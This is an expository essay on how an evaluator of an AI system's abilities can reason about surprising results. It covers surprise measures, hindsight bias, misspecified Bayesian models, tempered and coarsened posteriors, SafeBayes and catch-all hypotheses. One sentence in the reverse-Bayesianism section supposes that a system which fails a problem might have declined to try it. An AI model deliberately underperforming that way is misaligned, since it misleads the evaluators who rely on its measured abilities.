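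Some change is normal as data accumulate, so Wang and colleagues derive limits for it. If the true mutual information has stayed the same, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the difference lies within

log(*m* + *n*) − log *n* ± √(2*m* log(2/ρ)) × log(*m* + *n*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

They call a rise above the upper limit "enlightenment" and a fall below the lower limit "frustration". An observer is frustrated when new data make the relation between input and output less clear, or when she learns nothing new from the data she keeps collecting.

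Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a toy system that returns the last digit of a whole number, starting with 100 observations of inputs up to 30. The measure stayed within its limits when they moved to larger inputs and the rule still held. It fell below the lower limit when they replaced the new outputs with random digits, or observed the same input a hundred times, and it rose above the upper limit when the larger inputs followed a different rule with new output values. Shannon and Bayesian surprise fluctuated in most of these tests without a clear signal. In a separate simulation of sensors mapping air pollution, the researchers used the measure to decide where to sample and which old data to discard, and the average error fell by between 24 and 76 per cent.

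For an evaluator, the input could be the type of problem and the output whether the system solves it. If difficulty stops predicting success, mutual information should fall, even if none of her hypotheses explains why. But the measure needs many observations and does not respond to a single result, so it would not register the corrected misprint. The formula also assumes that the possible inputs and outputs far outnumber the observations, so an evaluator who records only right and wrong answers would need an adjusted version, as Wang and colleagues did for the ten digits. The measure can also rise only because she has started testing a wider range of problems. It is better suited to monitoring a system over months than to judging a startling demonstration.

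### Surprise as a failure to explain

Some psychologists think that surprise has less to do with probability than with explanation. In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, Foster and Keane (2013) found that people rated familiar kinds of outcome in short stories as less surprising than unfamiliar ones. After eight further experiments, they argued in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* that the feeling of surprise is an estimate of the mental work needed to explain an event.

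On this view, an ability can remain surprising after it has become predictable. Once the evaluator has seen a hundred successes, she gives the next one a probability of about 0.9. That success then carries about 0.15 bits of Shannon surprise and almost no Bayesian surprise, though she may understand the system no better than at the start.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, give a mathematical account of a similar idea. They distinguish detecting a surprise from calculating its size afterwards, and argue that Bayesian surprise only calculates the size. People are startled when a brick comes through the window, even though they had never considered the possibility and so had no prior to revise. Baldi and Itti had themselves acknowledged this gap in *Of bits and wows* (2010), writing that how a learner realises that its whole class of models is unsatisfactory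 "has so far eluded precise formalizations".

Maguire and colleagues propose that people detect surprises by noticing patterns where their model predicts only noise. Their measure is randomness deficiency:

randomness deficiency = log₂(1 ÷ P(*x*)) − length in bits of the shortest description of *x*

If a coin is fair, thirty tails in a row is exactly as probable as any other sequence of thirty flips, and each sequence carries 30 bits of Shannon surprise. A typical sequence has no description shorter than itself, so its deficiency is about zero. Thirty tails has a much shorter description, and if that description takes 18 bits, the deficiency is 30 − 18 = 12 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁹ binary descriptions of 18 bits or less and 2³⁰ possible sequences, so fewer than 1 sequence in 2,000 can be compressed that far. The observer can therefore conclude that her fair-coin model is probably wrong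 before she has any alternative in mind.

Suppose an evaluator expects a system to solve about half of 40 problems, with successes scattered at random. It solves the 20 oldest and fails the 20 newest. Under her assumptions, this pattern of successes and failures is no less probable than any other, but she can describe it in a few words, and the description suggests that the system may have seen the older problems during training. She would have missed the pattern if she had looked only at the total score, which was 50 per cent, as she predicted.

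Maguire and colleagues tested whether people respond to such patterns by showing 130 students two real, randomly generated lottery tickets, each among four other sequences that a computer had selected to be more regular. About 65 per cent of the students identified each real ticket, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment shows that people use regularity as a clue, which worked here because the researchers had made the false tickets more regular.

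A striking pattern is not always a good clue. A cloud shaped like a dog is striking, but on reflection most people attribute it to chance. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every sequence, so in practice an observer relies on the patterns she happens to look for. If she looks for enough of them, she will find some by accident. Finding a pattern is therefore a reason to run another test, but it is not yet enough to establish which explanation is right.

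Treating surprise as missing explanation also carries a risk, because people can feel that they have explained something when they have not, for example by assuming that GPT-4 counts the way a person does. Feeling that an explanation is missing can mislead them too. *Learning From Surprise*, a review of research on surprise in education, warns that people tend to treat what is hard to understand as implausible. When an observer cannot imagine how a system could do something, she learns about the limits of her own knowledge and only indirectly about the system.

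### Hindsight bias

All the measures based on probability depend on what the observer believed before the result. People are bad at remembering their earlier beliefs. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it all along. *Learning From Surprise* lists it among the main obstacles to learning from surprising events.

Hindsight bias makes results look less surprising than they were. Suppose the evaluator, having seen the first success, recalls her prior for the general method as 0.4 when it was really 0.1. She then thinks she gave a success a probability of 0.39 instead of 0.135, which lowers its Shannon surprise from 2.9 bits to 1.4. If each result in a series looks only mildly surprising in retrospect, she may never notice that her forecasts are consistently too low.

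It can also make her too confident in the capability. If she updates on the success from her misremembered prior, her credence will be 0.92 instead of 0.67. She will have counted the success twice, first when it distorted her memory of the prior and again when she applied Bayes' rule.

*Learning From Surprise* cites evidence that people do better if they consider alternative outcomes, especially before they learn the actual one. An evaluator can do this by writing down, before she runs a test, how probable each possible result is, both overall and under each of her hypotheses. She should also note which results would be unexpected under all of them. Otherwise, when one of those results occurs, she can too easily persuade herself that her favourite hypothesis had allowed for it.

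## What if the surprise shows that your model is wrong?

When the system corrected a misprint in its problem, the evaluator's credences did not change, although the result suggested that neither of her hypotheses was right. Bayes' rule only moves credence among the hypotheses an observer has listed, so the observer cannot use it to find out that the right one is missing.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

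*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true process is among the observer's hypotheses, and M-open otherwise. For example, someone who draws from an urn of ten balls, each red or white, has an M-closed problem because one of the eleven possible numbers of red balls must be right.

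An observer of an unexplained capability almost always has an M-open problem. The evaluator's hypothesis that the system "has a general method" covers many possible mechanisms, which would succeed at different rates on different problems. She gave them all the same success rate of 0.9, so her hypothesis, taken literally, is false even if the system does have a general method.

Applied statisticians are used to working with wrong models. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that every model in use in the social sciences is false, and that an analyst with a moderate amount of data could often reject any of them. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, treats model checking as a way to explore how a model differs from the data, because the model is already known to be wrong. An observer can learn a great deal from a false model, but she needs to know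 how Bayes' rule behaves when the model is false.

### Convergence on the nearest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens as data accumulate and every hypothesis is wrong. In general, the posterior gathers on the hypotheses nearest to the true process, with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximate formula for the credence in a hypothesis H after *n* observations. With divergences in bits, it is

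credence in H ∝ prior of H × 2^(−*n* × (D(H) − D_min))

Here D(H) is the KL divergence per observation between the true process and H, and D_min is the smallest divergence of any hypothesis on the list. If one hypothesis is 0.01 bits further from the truth than the best one, its credence relative to the best halves every 100 observations. That ratio falls to about a thousandth of its original value after 1,000 observations and is practically zero after 10,000.

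The formula contains only the difference between the two divergences, so the posterior becomes just as sharp when the best hypothesis is a poor approximation as when it is a good one. An observer cannot tell from a confident posterior how well her best hypothesis approximates the truth.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart) proves convergence for much larger and more flexible sets of hypotheses, under extra conditions. These conditions matter because the posterior can otherwise fail to settle near the best hypothesis, even when the prior gives some credence to hypotheses with almost the same divergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) constructs examples of this failure.

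Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge when two wrong hypotheses are equally near the truth. Suppose a system solves half its tasks, and an evaluator considers only success rates of 0.3 and 0.7. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3, so her credence depends only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. A difference of six in either direction makes her more than 99 per cent sure of one of the rates. After 1,000 tasks, the probability of a difference at least that large is about 87 per cent. If she continues testing, she will eventually become just as sure of the other rate, and will keep switching between the two indefinitely.

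### One success rate for two kinds of task

Suppose an evaluator gives a system 1,000 tasks and assumes that it has the same success rate on all of them. In fact, there are two kinds of task: 500 that it solves with probability 0.95, and 500 that it solves with probability 0.15. It solves 550, the expected number. If she started with equal credence in every possible rate, her 95 per cent credible interval (a range to which her posterior gives a probability of 0.95) is now about 0.52 to 0.58, although no task in the test has a success rate in that range.

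The posterior favors 0.55 because it is the single rate closest to the truth. Its KL divergence, averaged over the two kinds of task, is 0.545 bits per task, compared with 0.552 for 0.60. The difference is tiny, but over 1,000 tasks it makes 0.55 about 170 times as credible as 0.60. The 0.545 bits by which 0.55 misses the truth do not affect the posterior. With 100,000 tasks, her interval would narrow to 0.547 to 0.553 but be no more useful. Jewson notes that, in general, collecting more data does not fix a misspecified likelihood.

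Her interval may still be accurate for the average success rate, depending on how she chose the tasks. The width of a posterior reflects how much the data would vary if the model were true, but her real error depends on how much they actually vary. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that credible intervals from a misspecified model therefore do not, in general, contain the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth as often as they should. The intervals can be too wide as well as too narrow, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), and both happen in the example.

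| How she chose the 1,000 tasks | Typical error in the observed average | How often her 95% interval contains the true average of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 of each kind | 0.009 | 99.9% |
| A random draw for each task | 0.016 | 95% |
| 50 batches of 20, with one kind per batch, picked at random | 0.057 | 41% |

A test has batches whenever it contains many variants of the same problem. The evaluator then has 1,000 results but only about 50 independent pieces of information on how common each kind of task is, so her interval should be more than three times as wide.

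### Predictive checks

An observer can look for this kind of fault with a posterior predictive check, which Gelman and Shalizi regard as a central part of Bayesian data analysis. She draws a success rate from her posterior, simulates 1,000 results with it, and repeats this many times. Then she picks a statistic T, some feature of the data that matters to her, and calculates how often the simulated data exceed the real data on it:

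*p* = probability that T(simulated data) > T(real data)

If *p* is very close to 0 or 1, the real data have a feature that the model would hardly ever produce.

The check works only with a suitable statistic. If the evaluator chooses the total number of successes, the model passes, because the simulated totals centre on the real total of 550. Average Shannon surprise does not reveal the fault either. With a success rate of 0.55, she expects 0.99 bits per task, which is also what she observes. The difference in success rate between the two kinds of task does reveal it, because almost all the simulated differences lie between −0.06 and 0.06, while the real difference is 0.80.

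She can compute that statistic only if she has already thought of the two kinds of task. If the system's answers vary between attempts, she can find the fault without thinking of them by giving it every task twice. If every task had a success rate of 0.55, the two results would match on about 50 per cent of tasks. They would actually match on about 82 per cent, because the system nearly always solves one kind and usually fails the other. She would then know that success rates differ between tasks, but not what distinguishes the tasks.

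Passing a test is weak evidence for a model that would have passed even if it were wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have found a flaw if there were one. Gelman and Shalizi recommend first deciding which error would undermine the conclusion the observer cares about, then choosing a statistic that is sensitive to that error.

### Discounting the data

Once the evaluator knows that her model is wrong, the simplest response is to trust the data less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

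tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^*w*

A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and with a weight of 0 she learns nothing. With a weight of 0.1, the 550 successes and 450 failures count as 55 and 45, and her 95 per cent interval widens from 0.52–0.58 to about 0.45–0.65.

The interval is still centred on 0.55 and still contains neither 0.95 nor 0.15. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) describes the general result that, in large samples, a fixed weight changes the posterior's variance but not its mean. Tempering would not have helped with the misprint either, because the two hypotheses had a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1.

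Tempering does solve the batch problem if the evaluator only wants to estimate the average. The right weight is the variance her model predicts for the observed average, divided by its actual variance. For the 50 batches this is about 0.075, so her 1,000 results carry about as much information about the average as 75 independent ones.

### Adding task type to the model

If the evaluator can tell the two kinds of task apart, she can estimate a separate success rate for each. With 475 successes out of 500 on one kind and 75 out of 500 on the other, her 95 per cent intervals are about 0.93 to 0.97 and 0.12 to 0.18. Each interval contains the true rate for its kind, and more data will now improve the estimates. If she cannot tell the kinds apart beforehand, three independent attempts at each of many tasks are enough to estimate the two rates and how common each kind is.

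Gelman and Shalizi fixed a model of American voters in the same way. In their first model, income had the same effect on voting in every state, though some states were more Republican than others. When they plotted survey answers against the model's predictions, the two did not match, so they let the effect of income vary by state. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the new model failed too, especially for separate ethnic groups, so they expanded it again.

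An evaluator could go on like this for a long time, because the tasks within each kind surely differ a little too, and with enough data she could reject any small number of success rates. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) illustrates the problem with simulated data from two groups whose distributions are slightly lopsided. The fitted model assumed that every group follows a symmetrical bell curve. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured more and more groups, because it takes several bell curves to approximate one lopsided curve. An observer who trusted that posterior would conclude that there were many groups when there were only two.

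### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson's remedy is to update on a weaker claim about the data. Instead of assuming that the model produced exactly the data she observed, the observer assumes that it produced data close to them, because some small corruption may have come in between. The result is a coarsened posterior. When KL divergence measures closeness, it is approximately a tempered posterior whose weight depends on the number of observations:

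*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *n*/α)

The constant α represents how much error she will tolerate. For a success rate near one half, an expected error of ε in the observed rate corresponds to α = 1/(2ε²). With few observations, the weight is close to 1 and she updates almost normally. As she collects more, their combined effect levels off at that of about α observations.

Miller and Dunson test the idea on a yes-or-no experiment in which the true success rate is one half but faulty records make it look like 0.51. Under Bayes' rule, enough data will make an observer certain that the rate is not one half. If she starts at even odds and 51 per cent of 100,000 results are successes, her credence in one half falls below one in a million. With a tolerance of 0.02, α is 1,250, and her coarsened credence in one half levels off at about 0.96. The method can still detect larger discrepancies, and if the observed rate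 is 0.56, her coarsened credence in one half falls below 0.01.

In the mixed-task example, an α of 111 gives the weight of 0.1 after 1,000 tasks. If the evaluator keeps that weight fixed through 100,000 tasks, her interval narrows to 0.54–0.56, so the discount only delays her false precision. If she uses the coarsened weight instead, it falls to about 0.001 and the interval never becomes much narrower than 0.46–0.64, though even that range is in the wrong place for any particular task.

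Coarsening leaves an observer less certain than she could be if she overestimates the corruption, and the method does not estimate the corruption's size for her. Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, reports that coarsening was often robust in experiments, but that it has no formal guarantee of correctness, can fail in simple situations, and may require dozens of runs to choose the tolerance. Miller and Dunson themselves recommend modeling the corruption instead when that is easy.

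### SafeBayes

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) choose the weight from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries weights from 1 down to 1/256. For each weight, it goes through the data in order, forms a tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and measures that posterior's prediction loss on the next one. It selects the weight with the lowest total loss.

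SafeBayes differs from ordinary Bayesian prediction in its scoring rule. A Bayesian would average the hypotheses' predictions and calculate the Shannon surprise of that average. SafeBayes calculates the surprise for each hypothesis separately and then averages the surprises. Suppose two equally credible hypotheses give the next result probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, so the Bayesian score is 1 bit, but the average of their separate surprises is 1.74 bits. If both hypotheses had given 0.5, both scores would have been 1 bit. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree.

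Grünwald and van Ommen compared it with standard Bayes on simulated data. The aim was to predict a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. For about half the data points, the number was a simple sum of the four inputs plus random noise. The rest were "easy" points, where the inputs and the number were all exactly zero. The candidate models included the right formula, and their only error was the assumption that the amount of noise was the same everywhere.

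Standard Bayes favoured models with far too many inputs, made poor predictions, and was overconfident about how good they were. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed even larger ones when there were 100 possible inputs. SafeBayes soon settled on four inputs. It needed about twice as much data as in a version without the easy points, as expected, because half the points contained almost no information. In that version, where the models were correct, standard Bayes did very well and SafeBayes did only slightly worse.

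The experiment shows that an observer cannot always rely on convergence to the nearest hypothesis. The nearest one was on the list and would have predicted well, but for a long time the posterior gave it little weight. A mixture of many bad models fitted the data better, by the Bayesian score, than any single model could. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their test was "evilly chosen" and that it is unclear how often real data cause the same problem.

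SafeBayes would do little for the evaluator with the mixed tasks. It selects a small weight only if the posterior fails to concentrate, and hers concentrates very well on 0.55.

Other automatic methods also disagree on the weight. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression that left out an important input, much as the evaluator left out task type. SafeBayes and one form of cross-validation (which tests a model on data held back from fitting) gave weights that approached a constant as the sample grew. Another form, Bayesian cross-validation, gave weights that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size. An observer would therefore become ever more certain as her data grew if she used SafeBayes, but not if she used Bayesian cross-validation.

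### Single results that dominate

A wrong model can also give one result far too much influence. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a system fails one task in a million or one in ten. After 100 successes, the odds are about 38,000 to 1 that it is the nearly perfect system. Then someone marks a correct answer as wrong. A recorded failure is 100,000 times as probable if the system fails one task in ten, so the odds become 2.7 to 1 against the nearly perfect system.

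Jewson traces this weakness to the logarithm. A result's Shannon surprise grows without limit as the probability that a hypothesis gives it approaches zero, so one stray observation can outweigh everything else. Some statisticians use heavy-tailed models, which make extreme results more probable. Others replace Shannon surprise with a different measure of error, or loss, which gives a Gibbs posterior. But different losses can lead to different answers when the model is wrong. The scale of a loss is also arbitrary, so the observer has to choose a weight again.

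A simpler remedy here is for the evaluator to allow for a 1 per cent chance that any answer was marked incorrectly. The same 101 results then leave the odds at about 3,100 to 1 in favour of the nearly perfect system. The suspected fault is now part of her model, where it affects only the results it could explain. A general discount would also have weakened the evidence from the 100 successes.

Statisticians have not settled on one method. Jewson's review calls the field new and fast-moving, and notes that a single weight cannot, in general, give the right uncertainty for every parameter of a model. A more flexible model may help, but Jewson warns that even very complex models can be misspecified.

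### Is it Bayesian to check a model and then change it?

Some Bayesians object to the whole procedure. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who held that testing a model without stating an alternative has no place in Bayesian statistics. An observer who is willing to consider other hypotheses should include them from the start and calculate a posterior over the larger set. On this view, the evaluator made her mistake before the first task, when she gave no credence to the possibility that success rates differ. If she now drops her model because it fails a check, her new credences do not follow from her old ones by Bayes' rule.

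Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every hypothesis that might be true. Adding a catch-all hypothesis to cover the rest can substantially change the posterior. The theorems on convergence to the truth also assume that the truth is on the list. An observer who relies on them without checking that assumption has, in effect, assigned zero probability to discovering that she is wrong.

They also point to how scientists behave. By the early twentieth century, physicists knew of enough anomalies, including one in Mercury's orbit, to see that Newtonian physics needed changing, even though they didn't yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. It would have been strange to tell them to ignore the anomalies until they had a rival theory with a prior.

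Gelman and Shalizi would rather expand a model than replace it, and this removes some of the conflict. The evaluator's new model has two success rates, and her old model is the special case in which they are equal. She can assign a prior to the larger model and apply Bayes' rule within it. Only the step from the smaller model to the larger one falls outside the rule.

That step is risky because she has used the same data to find the new model and to support it. If she had tried 100 irrelevant ways of dividing the tasks in two, about five would have passed the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. A gap of 0.80 is far too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 0.07 could easily be. She can guard against mistaking chance for a real difference by testing the new model on fresh tasks.

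The objection is right that Bayes' rule does not specify when to check a model or how much misfit to accept. Gelman concedes that this philosophy is underdeveloped, according to a review by the psychologist Brian Haig in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*. But this is no reason for the evaluator to keep believing in a single success rate once she has seen 95 per cent on one kind of task and 15 per cent on the other.

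### When a discount is enough

Whether the evaluator needs a new model depends on what she wants to know. A discount is enough if her nearest hypothesis already answers her question and she is merely too sure of it. This is so when she wants the average success rate and her tasks came in batches, or when she suspects small errors that she cannot describe but can bound.

She needs a new model if the nearest hypothesis in her current one doesn't predict what she wants to know. Suppose she plans to use the system for work in which 90 per cent of the tasks are of the harder kind. It will succeed on about 23 per cent of the tasks overall. Her original interval of 0.52–0.58 and the discounted interval of 0.45–0.65 both exclude that figure, but the model with two success rates predicts it correctly. Gelman and Shalizi suggest checking whether a model's errors look like noise, as they should if the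 model is adequate. If the errors follow a pattern, as they do when nearly all the failures are on one kind of task, a wider interval will not help.

The hardest case is when a model fails a check and the evaluator cannot think of a better one. For example, repeating the tasks may show that some are much harder for the system than others, but not what the hard ones have in common. She can still use a discounted estimate of the system's average success rate on tasks chosen in the same way. But on any single new task, she should expect a success rate close to either 0% or 100%, and she will not know which until the system has tried it.

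## How can you reason about explanations nobody has thought of?

An evaluator whose model fails a check may be unable to replace it because the right explanation has not occurred to her, or to anyone else. Philosophers and economists use the term awareness growth for thinking of a possibility for the first time. They disagree about how much credence to reserve for possibilities not yet thought of, and about how thinking of one should affect an observer's other credences.

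People can overlook even ordinary possibilities. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She knows what a pest is, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth could become one.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The usual way to leave room for unknown explanations is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if every explanation on the list is wrong. Without it, any explanation not on the list has a credence of zero.

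Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, define a hypothesis by the probabilities it assigns to possible observations. By this definition, the evaluator's two hypotheses are that the system solves 90 per cent of problems and that it solves 5 per cent. Her list is therefore incomplete without a catch-all covering every other way the system might behave, even though any system either has a general method or lacks one.

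The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that nobody can know the catch-all's likelihood. In a passage quoted in Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, he wrote that to find it "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". The evaluator can see how much this matters by giving the catch-all a prior of 0.1 and dividing the remaining 0.9 between her two hypotheses in the old ratio of 1 to 9. The unknown explanation might make success impossible, certain, or anything in between.

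| Successes in a row | Odds of general method to no method | Credence in the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | between 0.37 and 0.67 |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | between 0.42 and 0.97 |
| 10 | about 400 billion to 1 | between 0.24 and almost 1 |

More successes do not narrow the range. A system with the general method fails one problem in ten, so ten successes would be more likely under an unknown explanation that guarantees success than under the general method.

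Salmon proposed ignoring the catch-all and comparing only the hypotheses people have thought of. The odds in the table show that this is possible, because they do not depend on the catch-all. Rowbottom replies that beating the known rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth. If somebody thinks of a serious new rival that predicts the evidence equally well, support for the old favourite can drop sharply without any new evidence.

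### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that an observer can compare only the hypotheses on her list, and work out how she should extend the list. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

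In their method, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, the catch-all starts with a credence τ between 0 and 1, which she never specifies. The listed hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ in the proportions she would have used without a catch-all. After the tests, she cannot calculate a posterior for any hypothesis, because each one depends on τ and on the catch-all's unknown likelihood. She can still calculate the ratio between the posteriors of any two listed hypotheses, because these unknowns cancel when she divides one by the other.

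When she thinks of the contaminated strips, she carves the new hypothesis out of the catch-all. She asks what prior *p* it would have deserved, relative to the longer list, if she had thought of it before the tests. She then makes room for it by shrinking the other priors:

revised prior of an old hypothesis = (1 − *p*) × its original prior

She reduces the probabilities of all the old hypotheses by the same factor, so the ratios among them stay the same. Finally, she applies Bayes' rule to the five positive tests again, using the longer list of hypotheses. If all three hypotheses had equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

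Going back to the start solves what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once an observer has updated on an observation, she is certain of it, so under the ordinary rule it cannot support anything further. Yet the inspector is surely right to count the five positives as evidence for contamination, even though she saw them before she thought of that explanation.

The evaluator can treat the corrected misprint the same way. She had given that response a probability of 1 in 10,000 under both her hypotheses. Suppose she now considers a third hypothesis, that the system works out which problem the author meant to pose and answers that one. She gives this hypothesis a retroactive prior of 0.01 and thinks such a system would correct this misprint with probability 0.3.

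| Hypothesis | Original credence | Revised prior | Probability of the correction | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| No method | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
| Answers what the author meant | not on the list | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.968 |

The first two hypotheses are still in the ratio 1 to 9, but their combined credence is now only about 0.03. All the figures are relative to this list, which excludes the rest of the catch-all.

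The result depends heavily on the retroactive prior. A prior of 0.001 would give the new hypothesis a posterior of 0.75, while a prior of 0.0001 would give it 0.23. Hindsight bias is a particular danger because the evaluator chooses the prior after seeing the result that the hypothesis explains so well. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information. For example, the evaluator could check how often similar systems have responded to the evident meaning of a faulty question rather than its wording.

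They offer no rule for when to look for a new hypothesis, but they think the typical sign is a result that was very improbable under every listed hypothesis when more probable results were available, as with the misprint. But Rowbottom points out that people can misjudge what a theory predicts because nobody has yet worked out the right models for applying it. For example, it took more than a century to discover how much classical mechanics could predict. So before adding a hypothesis, the evaluator should ask whether a system with a general method would have corrected the misprint after all.

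A new hypothesis can also change how the evidence should be described. The inspector first recorded five infected dishes, but she had actually seen five positive strips. An evaluator should likewise keep the system's exact output, because recording only that it "understood the problem" builds one explanation into the data.

### Does the catch-all run out?

The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, and worried that later theories would have too little credence to stand a chance. If the catch-all starts with a credence of 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth theory gets about 1 in 10,000.

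Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving τ unspecified, though they add that a humble observer can imagine it as very close to 1. As a result, she can never say outright how probable any hypothesis is. They think she can usually leave out the catch-all and reason as if the truth were on her list. She needs the full procedure only when she extends the list. If she instead just chose a posterior for the new hypothesis, it would be unclear whether the old evidence had affected her choice.

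### Reverse Bayesianism

Keeping the old ratios fixed is a case of a more general principle that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. When an observer learns a fact in the ordinary way, she discards the possibilities it rules out and keeps the ratios among those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism requires the same restraint when she adds possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson state it for any two propositions A and B that cannot both be true and that both had some credence:

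P(A) ÷ P(B) before awareness growth = P(A) ÷ P(B) afterwards

This is often sensible. In one of their examples, someone is choosing between renting and buying a flat, and thinks her new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. If she then realises that her landlord might sell the flat she rents now, she has no reason to change her mind about the neighbours.

Steele and Stefánsson nevertheless reject the principle as a general rule, because a new possibility can give you reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less probable relative to an innocent friendship than it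 did before.

The same thing happens to an evaluator who has seen two successes and only then realises that the answers may have leaked. Suppose she gives a leak a retroactive prior of 0.05 and shrinks her two old hypotheses by the same factor. The odds of general method to no method are still 36 to 1, but the odds that the system will solve a completely new problem fall from about 7 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. She has kept the ratio between her old hypotheses, as Wenmackers and Romeijn require, but she could not also keep the ratio between her predictions of success and failure on the new problem.

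In a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, someone believes that the tails side of a ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so she gives heads and a lion a credence of 0.5 each. When she realises that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, her credence in a lion should fall, but her credence in heads should stay at 0.5. An evaluator is in the same position if she has always assumed that a system that fails a problem is unable to solve it, and then realises that a system might decline to try. Her credence that the system will solve the problem can stay the same, but her credence that it is unable to should fall.

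Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reply that these examples combine two steps. The observer first becomes aware of the possibility, which leaves all the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it, which changes some of them. Steele and Stefánsson call this division artificial because nothing happens between the two steps that she could have learned from. They are probably right about the psychology, but the two steps are still a useful routine. An evaluator is less likely to revise her beliefs arbitrarily if she keeps the old ratios by default and then checks whether the new possibility affects each one. Steele and Stefánsson offer a restricted version of the principle, which applies when the new possibility favours neither A nor B and the observer's credences in both are otherwise unchanged. They admit that this version is true by logic alone, so it cannot help her decide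 whether those conditions hold.

Awareness growth can make an observer either more or less certain. One measure of her uncertainty is entropy, the Shannon surprise she should expect on learning which of her hypotheses is true. When the evaluator thinks of a leak after two successes, her entropy rises from 0.18 to 1.04 bits, because she had nearly settled on the general method and now has a serious rival to it. When she thinks of the possibility that the system answers what the author meant, her entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.22 bits, because the new hypothesis explains the misprint much better than the old ones.

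### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that one can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. For example, someone holding a wrapped book may never have heard of short stories and be able to think only of novels and poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient still has good reason to expect something else. De Canson is replying to critics who doubt that the catch-all needs special treatment, because they think nobody can tell how evidence bears on it without knowing what it contains.

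Ordinary hypotheses can be just as obscure as "something else". A layperson who hears that physicists are considering supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither theory any better than "something else", but nobody objects to her having credences about them. De Canson also argues that standard Bayesian theory already contains the catch-all. Anyone with a credence that the book is a novel or a poetry collection must also have a credence that it is neither. Awareness growth then only divides an old possibility more finely. When the recipient learns about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again".

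Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp a proposition that covers all the other ways the world might be. They also want a theory that applies to people who don't suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete. For people who do suspect it, they accept a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever those people may have overlooked.

An evaluator of an AI system should have such suspicions, so this disagreement matters little for her. De Canson argues persuasively that she can have evidence about the catch-all's prior. If researchers often find methods they had not predicted, as they did with clock arithmetic, that prior should be high. But Salmon's objection was about the likelihood. In the table of successes, the catch-all's prior was 0.1 throughout, and the wide ranges came entirely from not knowing how well the missing explanation would predict success. A record of past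 oversights shows how often lists of explanations were incomplete, but it is much weaker evidence about that likelihood.

### Changing a causal model after a surprise

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study what happens when an agent sees something she had thought impossible. Their agent has credences over causal models, which are sets of equations stating how some variables affect others. She also has fallback credences, which she need not know in advance, to use if the evidence rules out every model she currently believes.

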